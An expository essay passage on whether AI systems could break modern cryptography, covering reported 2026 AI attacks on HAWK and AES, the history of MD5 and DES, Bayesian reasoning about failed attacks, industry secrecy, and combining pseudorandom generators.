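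The cryptographer Matthew Green reached a similar view in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), written the day after Anthropic announced its attacks on HAWK and AES. He compares designing a symmetric cipher to dragging a tractor into quicksand and then burying it under cement, and he doubts that many more hours of intelligent work will break such a cipher. Public-key schemes worry him more because they depend on a handful of convenient mathematical objects that too few people have studied.

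Anthropic's announced results fit this argument, since the same Claude model badly weakened HAWK but could not get past 7 rounds of AES-128. But Claude also did well against SpoC and LEA, two symmetric designs that have had far less scrutiny than AES, so AES may owe its resistance as much to careful selection as to its lack of neat structure.

### The structure nobody can see

In Blockworks' newsletter *Can blockchains save the internet?*, Eli Ben-Sasson, co-founder of the cryptography company StarkWare, says the point of hash functions is "that they have no structure". When cryptographers call a function unstructured, they mean that nobody knows a structure that helps an attacker. Anyone can still write a hash function or a cipher as a system of equations, as Courtois and Pieprzyk did for AES, so the newsletter's conclusion that hackers have no equations to work with is not literally true.

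Cryptographers have misjudged the security of a hash function before. Ron Rivest designed MD5 in 1991 from additions, rotations and simple logical operations, with no number theory. In 2004 Xiaoyun Wang and her colleagues published collisions, which are pairs of different messages with the same MD5 hash. They had found a way to choose small differences between two messages so that the differences cancelled out during the computation. A laptop can now produce a collision in seconds. Yet nobody has found a practical way to construct a message with a given MD5 hash. The best published method takes about 2^123 steps, compared with 2^128 for trying messages at random. MD5 no longer has the collision resistance it was designed for, but as far as anyone knows it is still one-way.

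Schneier's remedy of adding rounds takes little computing time. AES with 128 rounds would take about 13 times as long as AES-128, so a player could still generate 10,000 moves in roughly 13 microseconds. All the known shortcuts against AES become less effective as the number of rounds grows. But in 1999 Alex Biryukov and David Wagner described slide attacks, which take the same amount of work however many rounds a cipher has, provided that the rounds are identical. AES avoids these attacks by using different round keys. Extra rounds would also offer little protection against a practical 3-SAT algorithm. If its running time grew as n², a formula 13 times as long would take only about 170 times as much work.

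The variety of candidate one-way functions is similarly limited as evidence of safety. AI Frontiers argues that it would be very surprising if some trick undid all of them. That is a good argument if each function needs its own trick. But by the theorem of Liu and Pass, an efficient method for one problem, finding the length of the shortest fast program for a string, would defeat every candidate, including those nobody has thought of yet. The candidates are therefore not independent chances of safety. Symmetric schemes' lack of algebraic structure makes it likely that public-key schemes will fall first, but it is weak evidence about whether a general method exists.

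### How much decades of failure prove

Suppose someone initially believes there is a 40% chance that no feasible attack on a cipher exists, a 30% chance that one exists within human reach, and a 30% chance that one exists but only a much stronger mind is likely to find it. Suppose also that decades of human work would find an attack within human reach 90% of the time, and a harder one 1% of the time.

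If the decades pass and nobody finds an attack, Bayes' rule gives the new probability of a harder attack as

(0.30 × 0.99) / (0.40 + 0.30 × 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.99) = 0.297 / 0.727 ≈ 41%.

The table adds a later search that also fails, this one by an AI that would find 99% of the attacks within human reach and 30% of the harder ones.

| | No feasible attack | Attack within human reach | Harder attack |
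|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| After people fail | 55% | 4% | 41% |
| After the AI also fails | 66% | under 0.1% | 34% |

People's failure to find an attack nearly rules out one they could have found. It also makes a harder attack more likely, because some of the probability removed from the easier attack shifts to the harder one. The chance that a superintelligence has something to find therefore falls only from 60% to 45%. A failed search by a stronger reasoner is better evidence, but only if the search had a real chance of success. If Claude's week-long search for attacks on AES had a 3% chance of finding a harder attack if one existed, its failure should barely change anyone's estimate.

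AI Frontiers gives some reasons to think that human failure to break a cryptosystem is weaker evidence of its security than it seems. The main online archive for cryptography received about 2,300 papers in 2025, which suggests a few thousand active researchers and perhaps a few hundred for each branch of post-quantum cryptography. Attacks are also easy to check because they either recover the key or don't, so companies can train models on weakened ciphers and gradually strengthen the ciphers. Green points out that attacks requiring too much computation to run still need slow human review. AES has had more attention than the number of academics suggests, because the NSA has tested it privately.

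Breaking some schemes can change the starting probabilities for others. Suppose hidden attacks exist for either 60% or 10% of the schemes that have survived human study. Someone who thinks these two rates equally likely gives any particular scheme a 35% chance of having a hidden attack. If an AI that would find any such attack then breaks one scheme, the probability that the rate is 60% rises from 50% to 86% (0.30/0.35), and the next scheme's chance of having a hidden attack rises from 35% to 53%.

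If the AI had examined ten schemes and broken only that one, the chance of it breaking the next would instead fall to about 10%. Reports of the break would be the same in both cases, so nobody can interpret them without knowing how many attempts failed. The calculation also treats all ten schemes alike. Because public-key schemes need special algebraic structure, a break of HAWK should raise more concern about other lattice schemes than about AES. The claimed refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis should raise concern about both lattice schemes and AES.

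In *Why Can't We Break Cryptography?*, Lance Fortnow (2025) asks why cryptography has held up while computers have solved so many other problems that once seemed hopeless. He points to translation, Go, protein folding and practical programs for satisfiability. None of these methods works every time, but they work often enough to be useful. He calls the resulting world Optiland, where only the problems we want to be hard are hard.

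Fortnow's tentative explanation concerns compression. Machine learning finds a smaller description of its data by separating the pattern from the noise. Cryptographers design their output to look like pure noise, so a learning algorithm has no detectable pattern to use. Fortnow calls this only the beginnings of a theory and says he has no good formalisation of it.

A generator's output has a very short description, so the explanation must lie in how hard that description is to find. Learning usually proceeds by small improvements. A Go program that plays slightly better wins slightly more games, whereas an AES key with 127 correct bits produces output that looks as wrong as a random key's. This would explain why transformers struggled with permuted generators at quite small sizes. It does not apply to the attacks of 2026, in which Claude read the published designs and reasoned about their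 algebra without learning from the output. Fortnow's idea therefore gives some reason to expect that learning patterns from the output of a sound generator will fail, but little reason to expect that mathematical analysis of its design will.

### DES and the value of silence

A count of failed attacks includes only published attacks. IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the predecessor of AES, in the early 1970s, and the NSA reviewed it. The cipher's substitution tables came without a full explanation, and critics suspected that the NSA had planted a weakness in them.

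In 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, which follows a chosen difference between two inputs through a cipher. They found that DES resisted the method surprisingly well and that most changes to its tables made it weaker. Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, explained in 1994 that the team had known the technique by 1974 and had chosen the tables to withstand it. After discussions with the NSA, the team kept its design criteria secret because publishing them would have revealed a powerful method that worked against many ciphers.

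Schneier wrote in his 2013 essay *The NSA's Cryptographic Capabilities* that the technique broke a variety of academic and commercial algorithms that outsiders had thought secure. The lack of published attacks on those algorithms had been misleading for about 16 years. He thought it very probable that the NSA had further secret methods, but doubted that they could break a modern symmetric cipher in practice. Exhaustive search was then feasible up to somewhat under 80 bits, so a useful attack on a 128-bit key had to reduce the search by at least 48 bits. The best attack on DES reduced it by 17 bits and needed 70 terabytes of known plaintext. For public-key cryptography, he knew of no theory that limited how powerful such methods could become.

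AI companies had reasons for secrecy in 2026 as well. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, reportedly told staff to stop using the company's models on mathematical problems whose solutions could break encryption, because a breakthrough could "melt the internet". The Information first reported the message, which OpenAI has not confirmed. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Restricts AI Research Into Breaking Encryption* adds that the company moved its cryptographic work to a "need to know" basis rather than ending it.

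If a company that found an attack would keep it secret 80% of the time, hearing nothing should lower a 50% suspicion that it has found one only to 44%. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard even took the silence as evidence of a discovery. According to Digi24's summary of an article in The Times, he found it conspicuous that AI companies were publishing so much mathematics but almost nothing on encryption, and thought they were probably hiding such work or selling it to the government.

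Later events partly supported his view. On 30 November, when Anthropic released its lattice papers, NPR reported that fears of a hidden break had "proved unfounded". Two days later, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*, the NSA disclosed that several AI companies, which it did not name, had told the government about discoveries affecting encryption in current use. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* quotes a statement by the NSA and two other US bodies that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

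OpenAI and Anthropic then announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. ČT24's *OpenAI a Anthropic zrychlí zavádění pojistek před zneužitím svých systémů AI* dates their joint statement to Saturday, 5 December. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies are withholding their methods and exactly when they found the weaknesses. They plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years early.

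They did not name the affected schemes. According to Gongora's *Digital security*, Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, said AI companies had briefed him, and he advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. His advice fits the companies', because post-quantum standards replace RSA and elliptic-curve schemes but leave AES in place.

The joint statement also contains indirect evidence about generators. The companies said their findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which include SLH-DSA, the signature scheme built only from hash functions. A practical method for inverting every one-way function would break SLH-DSA. If the statement is accurate, neither company has found such a method. How the holders of a secret protect their own systems is also better evidence than their silence, and the NSA still approves AES with 256-bit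 keys for national security systems.

### What experts claimed in 2026

Press reports in late 2026 often conflated warnings about public-key schemes with warnings about cryptography in general. Digi24, citing The Times, reports that Fields Medalist Peter Scholze warned specifically that all public-key cryptography was in danger. An AI system from Anthropic had reportedly solved the Riemann hypothesis the week before, and Scholze estimated that breaking public-key cryptography was mathematically no harder than that.

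Scholze's comparison is about how hard an attack would be to find, and it assumes that one exists. A true theorem may have a proof that a good enough mathematician could find, but a fast classical algorithm for factoring may not exist, in which case no amount of ability will find it. Scholze also made no claim about symmetric ciphers, and in the post of 29 July Green explicitly expected them to hold up better.

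Scott Aaronson spoke about cryptography more broadly but claimed less about any one scheme. In early December he told AFP, in an article that The Standard carried, that "it would be a miracle if all of our cryptography" survived unscathed. This prediction would come true if a single scheme fell. He based it on how fast AI was advancing. A few days earlier he had written that he was virtually certain, from many reliable sources, that AI companies were holding back at least one sensational result in cryptography. UNN's *AI laboratories may be sitting on "bombshell" revelations capable of triggering chaos*, which relays a Guardian article, notes that such a result might also be a proof that no shortcut exists. The joint statement of 5 December confirmed that unpublished weaknesses existed.

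Steven Murdoch, a computer scientist at University College London, argued in the same Guardian article that recent results had refuted the view that AI could not do interesting mathematics, and that nobody now knew the limits of AI. He expected the move to stronger encryption to be too slow, because the target date was around 2032. He did not claim that any particular cipher was broken.

Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, told AFP on 2 December that "it cannot be ruled out" that AI could undermine current encryption. AFP's article gives no grounds for this, and the same could be said of any scheme without a proof of security. In 2018, Schneier had found a break of symmetric cryptography unimaginable. In a brief blog post, *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis*, he called the July results early but "definitely something to watch".

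None of these experts claimed that secure pseudorandom generators are impossible. In *How to Respond Not if but When*, Knodel (2026) warns that weakening a hardness assumption does not necessarily break a scheme that uses it. She also quotes the cryptographer Vinod Vaikuntanathan, who said that cryptography "cannot depend solely on the hope that our existing assumptions survive AI".

### Combining several generators

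A user who does not know which generator will survive can use several at once. Let G₁, G₂ and G₃ be different generators with outputs of the same length. The user draws an independent seed for each and outputs

G₁(s₁) ⊕ G₂(s₂) ⊕ G₃(s₃),

where ⊕ is XOR. The result is pseudorandom if at least one of the three generators is, and the user does not have to know which one.

To prove this, suppose that a distinguisher D can tell the combined output from coin flips with advantage ε, and that G₁ is the sound generator. Build a new distinguisher D′ against G₁ alone. Given a string z, D′ draws its own seeds s₂ and s₃, computes

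y = z ⊕ G₂(s₂) ⊕ G₃(s₃),

and returns D's verdict on y. If z came from G₁, then y is a normal combined output. If z consists of coin flips, so does y, because XORing coin flips with any independent string leaves them perfectly random. D′ therefore has exactly the same advantage ε against G₁, and it runs only slightly longer than D. Since G₁ is sound, ε must be negligible. The same argument works if G₂ or G₃ is the sound one.

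The proof requires that the seeds be independent and that no generator can read another's output. If a user ran the same generator twice on one seed, the two outputs would cancel to all zeros. A malicious program that could read G₁(s₁) could return the same string, cancelling it and letting the program's designer predict the rest.

A player of matching pennies could easily combine AES-256 in counter mode, the stream cipher ChaCha20 and a generator based on SHA-3, which have quite different designs. Generating the three 256-bit seeds would take 768 coin flips, or a little over an hour at five seconds a flip. Public-key hybrids use the same principle, but users have to send each other longer keys and signatures.

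How much safety comes from combining three generators depends on whether the same attack would break them all. Suppose a superintelligence has a 10% chance of breaking each one. If the risks were independent, it would have a 0.1% chance of breaking all three, and so the combination. Now suppose that 2 of those 10 percentage points come from a general method that would break every generator. The chance of breaking the combination is then just over 2%, and adding a hundred more generators could not bring it below 2%.

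### Levin's universal one-way function

Leonid Levin extended the idea of combining candidates by describing a single function that is one-way if any one-way function exists. A common textbook version of this function combines every possible program.

The function uses a list of all programs in order of length. It cuts an input of N² bits into N pieces of N bits, then runs the first program on the first piece, the second program on the second piece and so on up to the N-th, stopping each after N² steps. It outputs the list of results, with a blank for any program that has not finished. This takes about N³ steps, so the function is easy to compute.

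Suppose that some one-way function exists. The program that computes it has a fixed place in the list, say number 5,000,000. Once N passes 5,000,000, the universal function runs that program on a random piece of its input. Anyone who could invert the universal function would have to find an input for every piece, including that one, and so would invert the one-way function. If the one-way function is too slow to finish within N² steps, a modified version can use only a small part of its piece as real input and copy the rest to the output, which gives it enough time.

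Cryptographers can therefore rely on a definite function without guessing which candidate is sound, and the theorem of Håstad and his colleagues lets them turn it into a pseudorandom generator. But N must be impractically large before the function includes a cipher like AES. A compact program for AES takes about 1,000 bytes, or 8,000 bits, so about 2^8000 shorter programs come before it in the list, and the universal function would need an input of about 2^16000 bits to include it. At any size that fits in a computer, the function would run only very short programs, and nobody has reason to think any of those is one-way. Combining three well-studied generators is a better use of the same idea.

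Neither method helps if one-way functions do not exist. In that case no generator would be secure, including a combination of generators, and the universal function would be as easy to invert as the rest. This conclusion is also asymptotic, so a combination might still resist attack at the sizes in use, but no theorem would support that.

Schneier also considers this outcome in his essay. He writes that people could still communicate with one-time pads even against his godlike aliens, though he thinks pads are unusable for anything but specialised purposes.
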